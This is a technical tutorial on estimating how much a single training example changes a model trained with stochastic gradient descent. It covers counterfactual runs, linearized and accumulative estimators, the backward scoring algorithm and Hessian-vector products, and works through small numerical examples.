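# Replaying stochastic gradient descent to estimate the influence of a training example

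## What it means to remove one example from a training run

SGD-influence measures how much one training example changed a machine-learning model. It belongs to training data attribution, the study of how a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, defined it as the difference between the model that training would have produced without the example, with everything else unchanged, and the model that training did produce. They wanted it for data cleaning, so that a person with no special knowledge of the data could inspect a short list of suspect examples instead of the whole set. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, extended the idea to language models, with possible uses including data markets and copyright disputes.

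### Training as a sequence of small steps

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, written as a vector $\theta$. A small neural network has thousands of parameters and a large language model has billions. The training set consists of $N$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$, such as labeled images or passages of text. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters slightly against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on $z$.

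Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats that move many times. At step $t$ the algorithm takes a small group of examples, the mini-batch $S_t$, averages their gradients and moves the parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)$$

Here $|S_t|$ is the number of examples in the batch, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Hara and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 20 epochs with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.05, so each example contributed to 20 steps, each time with its gradient multiplied by 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. Large language models often train for a single epoch, in which case each example contributes to only one step.

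Two ideas from calculus recur in everything that follows. A first-order Taylor approximation replaces a curved function near some point by a straight line:

$$f(\theta+\delta) \approx f(\theta) + \langle\nabla f(\theta),\delta\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product (multiply matching entries, then add). The approximation is good for a small displacement $\delta$ and usually gets worse as $\delta$ grows. The gradient can be approximated in the same way, as $\nabla\ell(\theta+\delta)\approx\nabla\ell(\theta)+H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian describes curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. It has one row and one column per parameter, so for a model with a million parameters it would have a trillion entries, and practical methods avoid writing it out. The step Hessian $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average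 loss on the batch $S_t$, taken at $\theta_t$.

### The counterfactual run

The recorded run is the training that took place. The counterfactual run of Hara and colleagues starts from the same parameters, $\theta^{-j}_1=\theta_1$, and goes through the same batches in the same order with the same learning rates, except that $z_j$ is missing from every batch that contained it:

$$\theta^{-j}_{t+1}=\theta^{-j}_t-\eta_t\sum_{i\in S_t,\;i\neq j}\frac{\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^{-j}_t)}{|S_t|}$$

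The SGD-influence of $z_j$ at step $t$ is the difference $\theta^{-j}_t-\theta_t$. It is defined at every step, whether or not training has reached a minimum of the loss.

Removing $z_j$ from a batch leaves the divisor $|S_t|$ unchanged. A batch of 64 that loses $z_j$ contributes 63 gradients, and the update still divides their sum by 64. Dividing by 63 would give each of the other examples slightly more weight, so the comparison would mix the effect of removing $z_j$ with the effect of reweighting the others. With the old divisor, the two runs differ right after the first step that used $z_j$ by exactly $\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t)$, which is the contribution of $z_j$ to that step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule in different notation. It gives the example a weight $1+\epsilon$, so that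 $\epsilon=0$ is the recorded run and $\epsilon=-1$ is removal, and leaves the batch size in the denominator unchanged. Wang and colleagues also use this rule, but write the update as a sum with no divisor, which is equivalent to including $1/|S_t|$ in the learning rate.

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\ell(z;\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, whose gradient is $\theta-z$. With batches of one and a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the current example. If $\theta$ starts at 0 and the training examples are 4, 2, 4 in that order, it goes 0, 2, 2, 3. If the first 4 is deleted, the first step does nothing and $\theta$ goes 0, 0, 1, 2.5. The SGD-influence at the end is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. It was −2 straight after the deleted step, and each later step halved it because both runs moved halfway to the same example.

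Computing one example's SGD-influence exactly takes a second training run. Doing so for all $N$ training examples takes $N$ further runs, which Hara and colleagues consider a heavy demand even when $N$ is around 100. MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset used in much of this work, has 60,000 training images. Researchers therefore want to estimate SGD-influence from the recorded run alone.

### Choosing the counterfactual

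"The effect of removing $z_j$" can still mean several things. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates three decisions: what unit to remove, what happens to the data that come later, and what quantity to measure at the end. A method can be accurate for one combination of choices and wrong for another, so the user has to make these decisions before judging an estimate.

Take the unit first. Hara and colleagues delete the example from every epoch. Wang and colleagues delete it from one chosen step $t_s$ and leave it in place everywhere else. Their trajectory-specific leave-one-out is the change this causes in the loss on a test example $z_{\text{val}}$ at the end of the run,

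$$\ell(\theta'_T;z_{\text{val}})-\ell(\theta_T;z_{\text{val}}),$$

where $\theta'_T$ are the final parameters after the single deletion. They credit the notion to Hara and colleagues, and in a one-epoch run the two deletions are indeed the same. Over several epochs they are not. Deletion from one step isolates what one presentation of the example did. Someone who wants to know what the model would be like had a mislabelled image or a copyrighted text never been in the dataset needs deletion from every epoch.

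The effects of deleting each use of an example separately need not add up to the effect of deleting every use. Suppose the two 4s in the small run are one example used twice. Deleting only the first use changed the final parameter by −0.5, and deleting only the second leaves it at 2, a change of −1. Deleting both gives the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, a change of −2 rather than −1.5, because the second update toward 4 is larger when the first is removed.

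Suppose instead that the 4s are two separate but identical examples. Their trajectory-specific effects on the parameter are −0.5 for the early copy and −1 for the late one, and the difference comes only from their positions in the sequence. An influence function, the classical estimate, gives both copies the same value because it uses only the final model, multiplying the example's gradient there by the inverse of the Hessian. In the small run that gradient is −1 for both copies, and the estimate for each is −1/3. Insensitivity to order is one of Wang and colleagues' main criticisms of influence functions for language models, where a document's position in the sequence can considerably change how much of its effect remains in the final model.

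The decision about later data is easy to overlook because ordinary training doesn't require one. The dataset exists beforehand, and the counterfactual run reuses the recorded batches. But in reinforcement learning, a model gathers its own data by learning from the results of its actions, so changing one update can change the data that follows. Rege considers a learner that acts, receives a reward, updates and acts again. To find the effect of a weaker first update, one can keep the recorded second action or let the altered learner choose again. Rege gives a case in which the two choices give influences of opposite sign. The definitions of Hara and of Wang hold the later data fixed, so they are sound for a fixed dataset but only partial for a learner that gathers its own data.

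### One run or the average over many

Training the same network twice on the same data usually produces different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat a training run as one draw from a distribution over possible models. The effect of removing $z_j$ could mean either the change in this particular model, with its starting parameters and batch order held fixed, or the average change across fresh runs.

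SGD-influence keeps the randomness of training fixed when an example is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this single-model attribution and point out that it makes perfect prediction possible in principle, because only the choice of data can alter the outcome. If each retraining draws new randomness, some of the variation between models does not come from the data, and no attribution method can remove that part of the error.

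The effect of removing an example from one run may not hold in the next. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST under two data orders that differed only in which of two images of the same class came first. Existing attribution methods gave one of those images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Influence functions were among the unstable methods. Their formula gives two copies of an example the same score within one run, but the swap changes the final model and therefore the gradients the formula uses. The researchers worry that a person who deletes data based on one run may see no benefit in the next.

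The average effect of removing an example can hide how much the effect varies between runs. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples with the same average effect, one whose removal raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run and one whose removal raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. Someone who will retrain once should remove the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second. Similarly, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that in a small regression problem, the example whose removal most shifted the average prediction was not the one whose removal most changed the spread of predictions.

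Wang and colleagues argue for the fixed run because a company deploys one specific model, and the people with a stake in its data care about that model. That seems right for questions of accountability. The average is more useful for cleaning a dataset that other people will use to train new models. Ilyas and Engstrom note that a good fixed-run method can supply this average when repeated over many random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting point and the order). By symmetry, two identical examples have the same average effect over all orders, so giving duplicates equal scores is not a defect when estimating the average.

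Measuring the averaged effect by brute force takes a lot of compute. The evaluation in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on large-scale attribution, used the language model GPT2-small and covered 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, the experimenters trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 runs.

### From parameters to a score

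SGD-influence is a vector as long as the model's parameter list, and few people can do anything with it directly. Hara and colleagues reduce it to a single number with a query vector $u$:

$$\langle u,\ \theta^{-j}_T-\theta_T\rangle$$

They call this the linear influence. The choice of $u$ determines which change it approximates. If $u$ is the gradient of the model's output on some input, the linear influence approximates the change in that output. For an input that a logistic classifier labels negative, a positive influence on the raw score suggests that deleting $z_j$ might turn the label positive. If $u$ is the gradient of the loss on a test example, or the average gradient over a validation set (data kept out of training), it approximates the change in that loss. Bae and colleagues list the margin and the log probability as other quantities one might track. The quantity must have a usable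 gradient, which accuracy lacks, so people who care about accuracy generally track the loss instead.

In the small run, a test example with value 2 has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 1 at the final parameter, 3. The linear influence is therefore −0.5 for the early 4 and −1 for the late 4, while the true changes in test loss are −0.375 and −0.5. The linear estimate overshoots because the toy steps are very large and the loss curves upward. The error here comes entirely from linearizing the test loss, since both parameter differences are exact.

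Both scores are negative, which means that removing either example lowers the loss. Deleting just one of the 4s brings the final parameter closer to 2, which reduces the loss on this test example. Deleting both would not lower the loss, because the parameter would end at 1, as far below 2 as it now is above. A positive loss influence means that removal raises the loss, so the example was helping. These signs depend on subtracting the model with the example from the model without it, as Hara and colleagues do and as Wang does in the trajectory-specific definition. Mlodozeniec and colleagues subtract in the opposite order in their definition of influence, as do Wang and colleagues in the general leave-one-out formula of their introduction, so a reader has to flip the sign of those scores before comparing them.

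Researchers judge an estimate against the effects measured by retraining, usually by comparing how the two rank the examples. Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of values. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of examples that the two rankings order the same way, minus the share that they order oppositely. Both run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, but they can differ between those extremes. If two rankings of four examples differ only in the swap of two neighbours, Spearman correlation is 0.8 and Kendall's tau is 0.67. Hara and colleagues report Kendall's tau and Wang and colleagues report Spearman correlation, so their figures are not directly comparable.

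A ranking is enough for someone who only plans to inspect the ten most harmful examples. It is less useful for predicting how far the loss will fall, because estimates that were all half the true effects would still rank the examples perfectly. The two linear influences above, for example, rank the two 4s correctly even though one is too large by a third and the other by a factor of two.

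## Estimating the effect by linearizing every later update

Hara and colleagues estimate SGD-influence by tracking the difference between the parameters of the counterfactual run and the recorded run from one update to the next. The runs are identical until the first step that uses the example, which creates a difference. Their formula approximates how each later step changes that difference, using only the recorded run.

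### Deriving the estimator for one epoch

Suppose each example appears in exactly one batch, and let $s$ be the step whose batch contains $z_j$. Write $\delta_t=\theta^{-j}_t-\theta_t$ for the gap just before step $t$. The gap is zero up to step $s$, and right after that step it equals the missing contribution of $z_j$, as noted earlier:

$$\delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s)$$

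From step $s+1$ on, both runs use identical batches but at slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ. Subtracting the recorded update from the counterfactual one gives

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\bigl[\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t+\delta_t)-\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\bigr]$$

Both equations are exact, but this one calls for gradients at $\theta_t+\delta_t$, the parameters of a run that nobody has carried out. Hara and colleagues therefore replace the difference in brackets with its first-order Taylor approximation. Averaged over the batch, the difference is about $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the step Hessian, so

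$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The matrix $I-\eta_tH_t$ is the propagation factor of step $t$. Applying one factor for each remaining step gives the estimator:

$$\delta_T\approx(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s)$$

The factor for step $s+1$ is next to the gradient because it acts first, and changing the order of the matrices usually changes the product. Every quantity on the right-hand side comes from the recorded run.

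The propagation factors determine how much of an example's effect survives. Along a direction in which the batch loss has curvature $\lambda$, one step multiplies the gap by $1-\eta_t\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and constant curvature, 20 steps leave 12% of the gap where the curvature is 1 and all of it where the curvature is 0. Where the curvature is −0.5, the gap grows to 2.65 times its original size. Later training therefore mostly cancels an early example's effect along directions of high curvature, but the effect can last along flat ones.

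### A run with three steps

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and is trained with batches of one, a learning rate of 0.1 and the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, on examples $y=1,2,4$ in that order. Starting from 0, the parameter takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.29, 0.661 in the recorded run. Without the first example, it takes the values 0, 0, 0.2, 0.58. The SGD-influence of the first example is therefore 0.58 − 0.661 = −0.081.

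The gradient of the first example at the starting point is 0 − 1 = −1. Multiplying it by the learning rate of 0.1 gives an initial gap of −0.1. The curvature of this loss is 1 everywhere, so each of the two later steps multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The estimate is therefore −0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.081, which is exactly right.

The estimate matches the true difference because the gradient of a quadratic loss is linear in the parameters, so its first-order Taylor approximation is exact. This holds for any number of parameters. For linear regression with squared error, trained for one epoch, the formula gives the true parameter difference up to rounding error.

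If the third loss is instead $\tfrac14\theta^4$, its gradient is $\theta^3$ and its curvature is $3\theta^2$. The first two steps are unchanged, so the third begins with the recorded run at 0.29 and the counterfactual run at 0.2. They end at 0.28756 and 0.1992, a true difference of −0.08836. The estimate uses the curvature at 0.29, which is 0.2523, so it multiplies the gap of −0.09 by 0.97477. The result is −0.08773, about 0.7% too small in magnitude.

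### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a loss that is twice differentiable, since otherwise the Hessian may not exist. Many neural networks violate this requirement because they use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so their slope jumps at zero. Hara and colleagues state the assumption and then test their method on small networks built from ReLU units. The Hessian still exists at almost every setting of the parameters, but the linear approximation can fail when the two runs fall on opposite sides of a jump. Consider a model whose prediction is $\theta$ if $\theta$ is positive and 0 otherwise, with a target of 1 and a loss of half the squared error. At $\theta=0.05$ the gradient is −0.95 and the curvature is 1. If the counterfactual run is at −0.05, the linear approximation predicts a gradient of −1.05 there, but the true gradient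 is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves the counterfactual parameter up by 0.105 when it should stay put. Such crossings are less common when the gap between the runs is small, but they can still happen.

The gap must also be small for a second reason. The estimator uses the curvature at the recorded parameters, but the exact change in the gradient depends on the average curvature between the recorded and counterfactual parameters. In the $\tfrac14\theta^4$ example, the average between 0.2 and 0.29 is 0.182, but the estimator uses 0.252. Halving the gap would reduce the error in that step from 0.00063 to 0.00017, roughly a quarter of its size. This is why the method suits the removal of a single example, whose share of any one update is usually small. Hara and colleagues also prove bounds on the total error, including for losses that are not convex (bowl-shaped).

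Turning the parameter difference into a change in loss takes one more approximation. With the query vector $u=\nabla\ell(z_{\text{val}};\theta_T)$ for a test example, the full estimate is

$$\ell(\theta^{-j}_T;z_{\text{val}})-\ell(\theta_T;z_{\text{val}})\approx\Bigl\langle u,\ (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s)\Bigr\rangle$$

This linear approximation of the loss can be wrong even when the parameter difference is exact, as the earlier run with the two 4s showed.

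In a network, though, most of the error can come from the parameter difference itself. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and compared the estimates with the results of retraining with each example removed from one step. They used AdamW, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step separately, and derived an estimator to match it. They split the remaining error into the part due to the estimated parameter difference and a residual, which included error from the straight-line approximation of the loss and from rounding. The parameter difference accounted for the overwhelming majority of the error at all three learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.001. For a network like theirs, approximating the final loss more accurately would help little unless the estimator also approximated the updates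 better.

### Several epochs

When training lasts $K$ epochs, $z_j$ appears at steps $s_1,\dots,s_K$. Hara and colleagues treat each appearance as a separate deletion, carry its effect forward to the end of training with the same propagation factors, and add the results:

$$\delta_T\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s_k+1}H_{s_k+1})\,\frac{\eta_{s_k}}{|S_{s_k}|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_{s_k})$$

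We can compute the same estimate as a running total, multiplying it by the propagation factor at every step and adding the gradient term whenever $z_j$ appears.

Adding the effects of removing an example from each epoch introduces an error unrelated to the Taylor approximation, even with quadratic losses. This happens, for example, when SGD processes $y=1$ and $y=2$ twice in that order with a learning rate of 0.1, and we remove $y=1$ from both epochs.

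| Step | Example | Recorded parameter after the step | Parameter without $y=1$ | True gap | Summed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.2 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.361 | 0.2 | −0.161 | −0.152 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5249 | 0.38 | −0.1449 | −0.1368 |

The two columns agree until $y=1$ appears again at step 3. In the recorded run, the parameter is then 0.29 and the example raises it by 0.071. Without the first appearance, the parameter would be 0.2, further from 1, and the example would raise it by 0.08. Removing the second appearance from that run therefore undoes a larger update than the sum accounts for. The same thing happened earlier with the two 4s.

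The error comes from the propagation factor at step 3. It multiplies the gap by 0.9 because the batch loss has a curvature of 1, but all of that curvature comes from $y=1$, which is missing from the counterfactual batch. The counterfactual parameter does not move at step 3, so the existing gap should carry over unchanged. Setting the factor to 1 at that step gives a gap of −0.09 − 0.071 = −0.161, and the last step brings it to −0.1449, the true value.

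The sum is still the correct answer to a slightly different question. Give $y=1$ a weight $w$ in every update, where $w=1$ is the recorded run and $w=0$ is removal. The final parameter is then

$$0.38+0.153\,w-0.0081\,w^2$$

The slope of this curve at $w=1$ is 0.1368. Hara's sum extends that slope in a straight line to $w=0$, so it omits the squared term, −0.0081, which arises because the example was used twice. The sum gives the exact effect of a tiny reduction in an example's weight, scaled up to a full removal.

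None of this affects the counterfactual that Wang and colleagues use, which deletes $z_j$ from a single step. Both runs still include $z_j$ in their later batches, so its curvature belongs in the later factors.

### When the missing curvature matters

The size of the error depends on how much of the curvature along the gap comes from the example itself. In the extreme case, some parameter affects only that example's loss, as might happen with a word that occurs in only one document. Suppose this loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and training uses the example once per epoch, again with batches of one and a learning rate of 0.1, starting from $\theta=0$. Without the example, $\theta$ would stay at 0.

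After 10 epochs the parameter is at 0.651, so the true SGD-influence is −0.651, while the sum gives −0.387. After 40 epochs the true influence is −0.985 and the sum gives −0.066. By then the model has almost entirely fitted the example, so the example's gradient is nearly zero. The sum has also shrunk the effect of the early appearances, as if the counterfactual run were still being pulled toward 1. The estimate makes the example look almost irrelevant, although it alone determined the parameter. Outliers and mislabelled examples are the most likely to resemble this case, and they are the ones a person cleaning data most wants to find.

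Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduce the problem. With the training settings of Hara's image classifiers and a curvature of 1, the sum in this one-parameter case recovers 99.3% of the true effect. With a curvature of 100, it recovers about 41%. The shortfall depends roughly on the learning rate divided by the batch size, multiplied by the example's own curvature and the number of epochs.

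### The accumulative estimator

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, derive a recursion that puts the missing curvature back. When $z_j$ is not in the batch, the gap changes by the usual factor $I-\eta_tH_t$. When it is in the batch, their update is

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx\Bigl(I-\eta_tH_t+\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\nabla^2\ell(z_j;\theta_t)\Bigr)\delta_t+\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t)$$

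The extra Hessian term cancels the contribution of $z_j$ to $H_t$, leaving only the curvature of the examples in the counterfactual batch. The recursion is exact for quadratic losses over any number of epochs, so it gives −0.1449 in the table and the true values in the one-parameter case above. For other losses, it still relies on the Taylor approximation. It reduces to the original estimator when each example appears only once.

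The researchers also claim that for strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the error of Hara's sum shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. A small example contradicts this. Suppose a single parameter is trained with the squared loss on the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 as one batch. It settles at 1, and without the 4 it would settle at 0, so the true difference is −1. Hara's sum tends to −0.75 however long training lasts, while the recursion tends to −1. The correction therefore helps more in such a problem than the paper's theory implies.

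Shi and colleagues tested both estimators against retraining on three two-class problems: census records from the Adult dataset, posts from two computer-hardware newsgroups, and MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. Each of 20 runs used 400 training and 400 validation examples. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between the estimated and true changes in validation loss, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses.

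| Model | Data | Summed estimate | Accumulative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adult | 0.972 (0.00) | 0.977 (0.00) |
| Logistic regression | Newsgroups | 0.909 (0.07) | 0.969 (0.00) |
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 0.974 (0.00) | 0.985 (0.00) |
| Two-layer network | Adult | 0.406 (0.13) | 0.422 (0.13) |
| Two-layer network | Newsgroups | 0.225 (0.16) | 0.263 (0.16) |
| Two-layer network | MNIST | 0.401 (0.15) | 0.406 (0.15) |

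The clearest gain is for logistic regression on the newsgroup posts. For that task, the researchers also compared the 10% of examples each estimator ranked as most influential with the true top 10%, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of examples two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The index rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and its standard deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.02. For the neural networks, every gain in the table is much smaller than the spread between runs. A small gain could still be consistent if both estimators scored the same 20 runs, but the standard deviations alone are not enough to tell. Both estimators rank examples much less accurately for the networks than for logistic regression, and restoring the missing curvature closes little of that gap.

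The main result for neural networks is a 38% average improvement in Kendall's tau on data with noise added to the features. Most of that average comes from one of the five settings, the newsgroup posts, where tau rose from 0.05 to 0.11 and neither ranking is much use. The other four settings improved by about 20% on average. With randomly flipped labels, the average improvement was 6.6%.

Longer training widened the gap between the recursion and the sum, as the one-parameter case would suggest. Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the newsgroup posts for 40 epochs and averaged over 10 seeds. For logistic regression, the recursion's root-mean-square error was 1% lower than the sum's at epoch 2 and 86% lower by epoch 38. For the neural network, the sum's top-10% Jaccard index fell from 0.82 to below 0.7 over the same period, while the recursion's stayed above 0.8. These are the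 most pronounced results among the configurations they tried. Across the network configurations, the recursion reduced the error at epoch 38 by 32% to 46%. The reduction was greater with larger batches, which is a little surprising because a larger batch makes the missing term smaller. This is probably because the other errors shrink too, so the missing term makes up a larger share of the total.

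They also used the scores to clean data, removing the examples with the most harmful estimated influence and retraining with five seeds for each dataset. On MNIST, deleting 10 examples chosen with the recursion reduced the test error from about 0.875% to 0.72%, roughly 15 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the recursion's best error was 15.5%, against about 15.8% for the sum. The differences favor the recursion but are small.

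The same correction also applies to other estimators that add up the effects of an example's separate appearances in training. The correction raised Kendall's tau on MNIST for the data value embedding of Wang and colleagues, which stores one vector per training example, from 0.777 to 0.846 after 4 epochs and from 0.666 to 0.701 after 32. It left the top-10% overlap at 0.039 for an estimator built for the Adam optimizer, a relative of AdamW, because that estimator misses most of the influential examples for reasons other than repeated appearances.

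The recursion's major drawback is the amount of computation it needs. In Hara's sum, the propagation factors are the same for every example, so one backward pass through the run, with one Hessian-vector product per step, is enough for the whole training set. In the recursion, the factors depend on which example is missing, so each example needs its own gap vector and its own Hessian-vector product at every step. Shi and colleagues estimate that the recursion takes about $n$ times as much computation as the sum for $n$ training examples.

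A Hessian-vector product usually takes at least as much compute as the gradient in an ordinary training step. Scoring all $n$ examples with the full recursion can therefore take as long as the $n$ retraining runs it is meant to replace, and retraining gives the exact answer.

Shi and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation, including restricting it to the last layer, saving only some of the model states and interpolating between them, correcting only in the early epochs, and applying the correction at random half the time. Each loses some accuracy. It is simpler to use Hara's sum to pick a short list of suspect examples and then retrain without each one in turn. However, the list can miss an example that the model has memorized, because the sum can give it a low score.

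## Recording the run and working backward through it

Hara's sum would take as much computation as retraining if we carried each example's gap through the run separately. Hara and colleagues instead carry the query vector backward through the run. Their first algorithm records information during training, and their second uses that record afterward to score every example.

### The two algorithms

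The training algorithm is ordinary SGD with one extra instruction. At each step $t=1,\dots,T-1$, it

1. saves the batch indices, the learning rate and the current parameters, $(S_t,\eta_t,\theta_t)$;
2. makes the usual update to get $\theta_{t+1}$.

The inference algorithm takes a query vector $u$ and sets a score $L_j$ to 0 for every training example. Then, for $t=T-1$ down to $1$, it

1. loads $(S_t,\eta_t,\theta_t)$;
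2. adds to the score of each example $j$ in the batch: $L_j\leftarrow L_j+\bigl\langle u,\ \tfrac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t)\bigr\rangle$;
3. replaces the query vector: $u\leftarrow u-\eta_tH_tu$.

The saved parameters are those from before the update, because SGD computed the batch's gradients at those values. The final parameters $\theta_T$ are those of the trained model, and the query vector usually depends on them.

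The loop gives the same result as the sum in the previous section because each propagation factor is a symmetric matrix. Moving a symmetric matrix from one side of an inner product to the other doesn't change the value, so

$$\bigl\langle u,\ (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,g\bigr\rangle=\bigl\langle (I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\cdots(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\,u,\ g\bigr\rangle$$

The left side applies the factors to one example's gradient $g$, while the right side applies them to $u$, starting with the last step of training. The right-hand product depends on the example only through the step $s$ where it stops, so a single sweep backward from the end of training produces the value of $u$ needed for each example.

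### The three-step run, backward

The earlier one-parameter run used the examples 1, 2 and 4 in that order, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 everywhere. The parameter started at 0 and moved to 0.1, 0.29 and then 0.661. Suppose the quantity of interest is the final parameter, so that $u$ starts at 1.

| Step | Example | Parameter before the step | Gradient | $u$ on arrival | Score | $u$ afterward |
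|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.29 | −3.71 | 1 | −0.371 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 0.9 | −0.171 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.81 | −0.081 | 0.729 |

Retraining without each example in turn gives final parameters of 0.29, 0.49 and 0.58, so all three scores are exact. The last score matches the earlier calculation, which followed the gap forward through the run.

For the loss on a test example with value 2, $u$ would start at 0.661 − 2 = −1.339. This would multiply every score by −1.339, giving 0.497, 0.229 and 0.108. All are positive, so removing any of the examples would raise the test loss.

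At each step, the scoring has to come before the update to $u$. In the reverse order, each example's effect would also be multiplied by the factor from its own step, and example 1 would get a score of −0.0729 instead of −0.081. In this run, every score would be 10% too small in magnitude and the ranking would stay the same, so comparing rankings wouldn't catch the bug.

An example that appears in several epochs gets a contribution from each appearance. In the earlier run that used 1 and 2 twice, the example 1 gets −0.0639 from its second appearance and −0.0729 from its first, which add up to the −0.1368 in that table.

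### Computing $H_tu$ without the Hessian

The last line of the loop needs the product of the step Hessian and $u$. Hara and colleagues compute it from the identity

$$H_tu=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla_\theta\bigl\langle u,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\bigr\rangle$$

The product of the Hessian $\nabla^2\ell(\theta)$ and a vector $u$ is the gradient of the inner product $\langle u, \nabla\ell(\theta)\rangle$ with respect to $\theta$, with $u$ held fixed. The inner product is $\sum_i u_i\,\partial\ell/\partial\theta_i$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta_k$ is $\sum_i u_i\,\partial^2\ell/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_k$, which is row $k$ of the Hessian times $u$.

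If the loss is $\theta_1^2\theta_2$ and $u=(1,2)$, the gradient of the loss is $(2\theta_1\theta_2,\ \theta_1^2)$, and its inner product with $u$ is $2\theta_1\theta_2+2\theta_1^2$. The gradient of this inner product is $(2\theta_2+4\theta_1,\ 2\theta_1)$, which equals $(10,2)$ at $\theta=(1,3)$. The Hessian at that point has rows $(6,2)$ and $(2,0)$, and multiplying it by $u$ also gives $(10,2)$.

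Automatic differentiation, which machine-learning libraries use to compute gradients, finds the gradient of a single number in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute that number. A Hessian-vector product therefore takes a few times as long as a gradient and doesn't require building the Hessian matrix. The code has to treat $u$ as a constant, or the library may also differentiate through the calculation that produced it.

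Scoring the batch and updating $u$ can share most of their computation. Let $s_i=\langle u,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\rangle$ for each example in the batch. Multiplying $s_i$ by $\eta_t/|S_t|$ gives the example's score, and the gradient of the average $s_i$ with respect to $\theta_t$ is $H_tu$. An automatic differentiation library can compute every $s_i$ without storing separate gradients, because $s_i$ is the rate at which the loss on $z_i$ changes as the parameters move along $u$.

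### Backward or forward

A backward pass scores every training example for one query. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, arrange the scores for many queries as a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example:

$$Y=V^\top J$$

Each column of $V$ is a query vector, and each column of $J$ is the derivative of the final parameters with respect to one example's weight. A backward pass computes one row of $Y$. The scores measure the effect of adding weight, so they have the opposite sign from removal scores.

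A forward pass computes one column. It starts with one example's scaled gradient, multiplies it by the propagation factor of each later step, and ends with the estimated change in the final parameters. Taking the inner product of that vector with each query vector then takes little computation. Hara and colleagues used one backward pass to estimate the influence of 50,000 MNIST training images on the average validation loss, which would have taken 50,000 passes with the forward method. But the forward method needs only one pass to estimate the effect of one document on thousands of test prompts.

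The forward pass moves in the same direction as training, so it can run alongside training without any saved states. But the user must choose the example beforehand, and retraining without that example usually takes no more computation and is exact. The forward pass is more useful for a weighted mix of examples, or for an effect so small that it would be lost to rounding error when comparing two runs.

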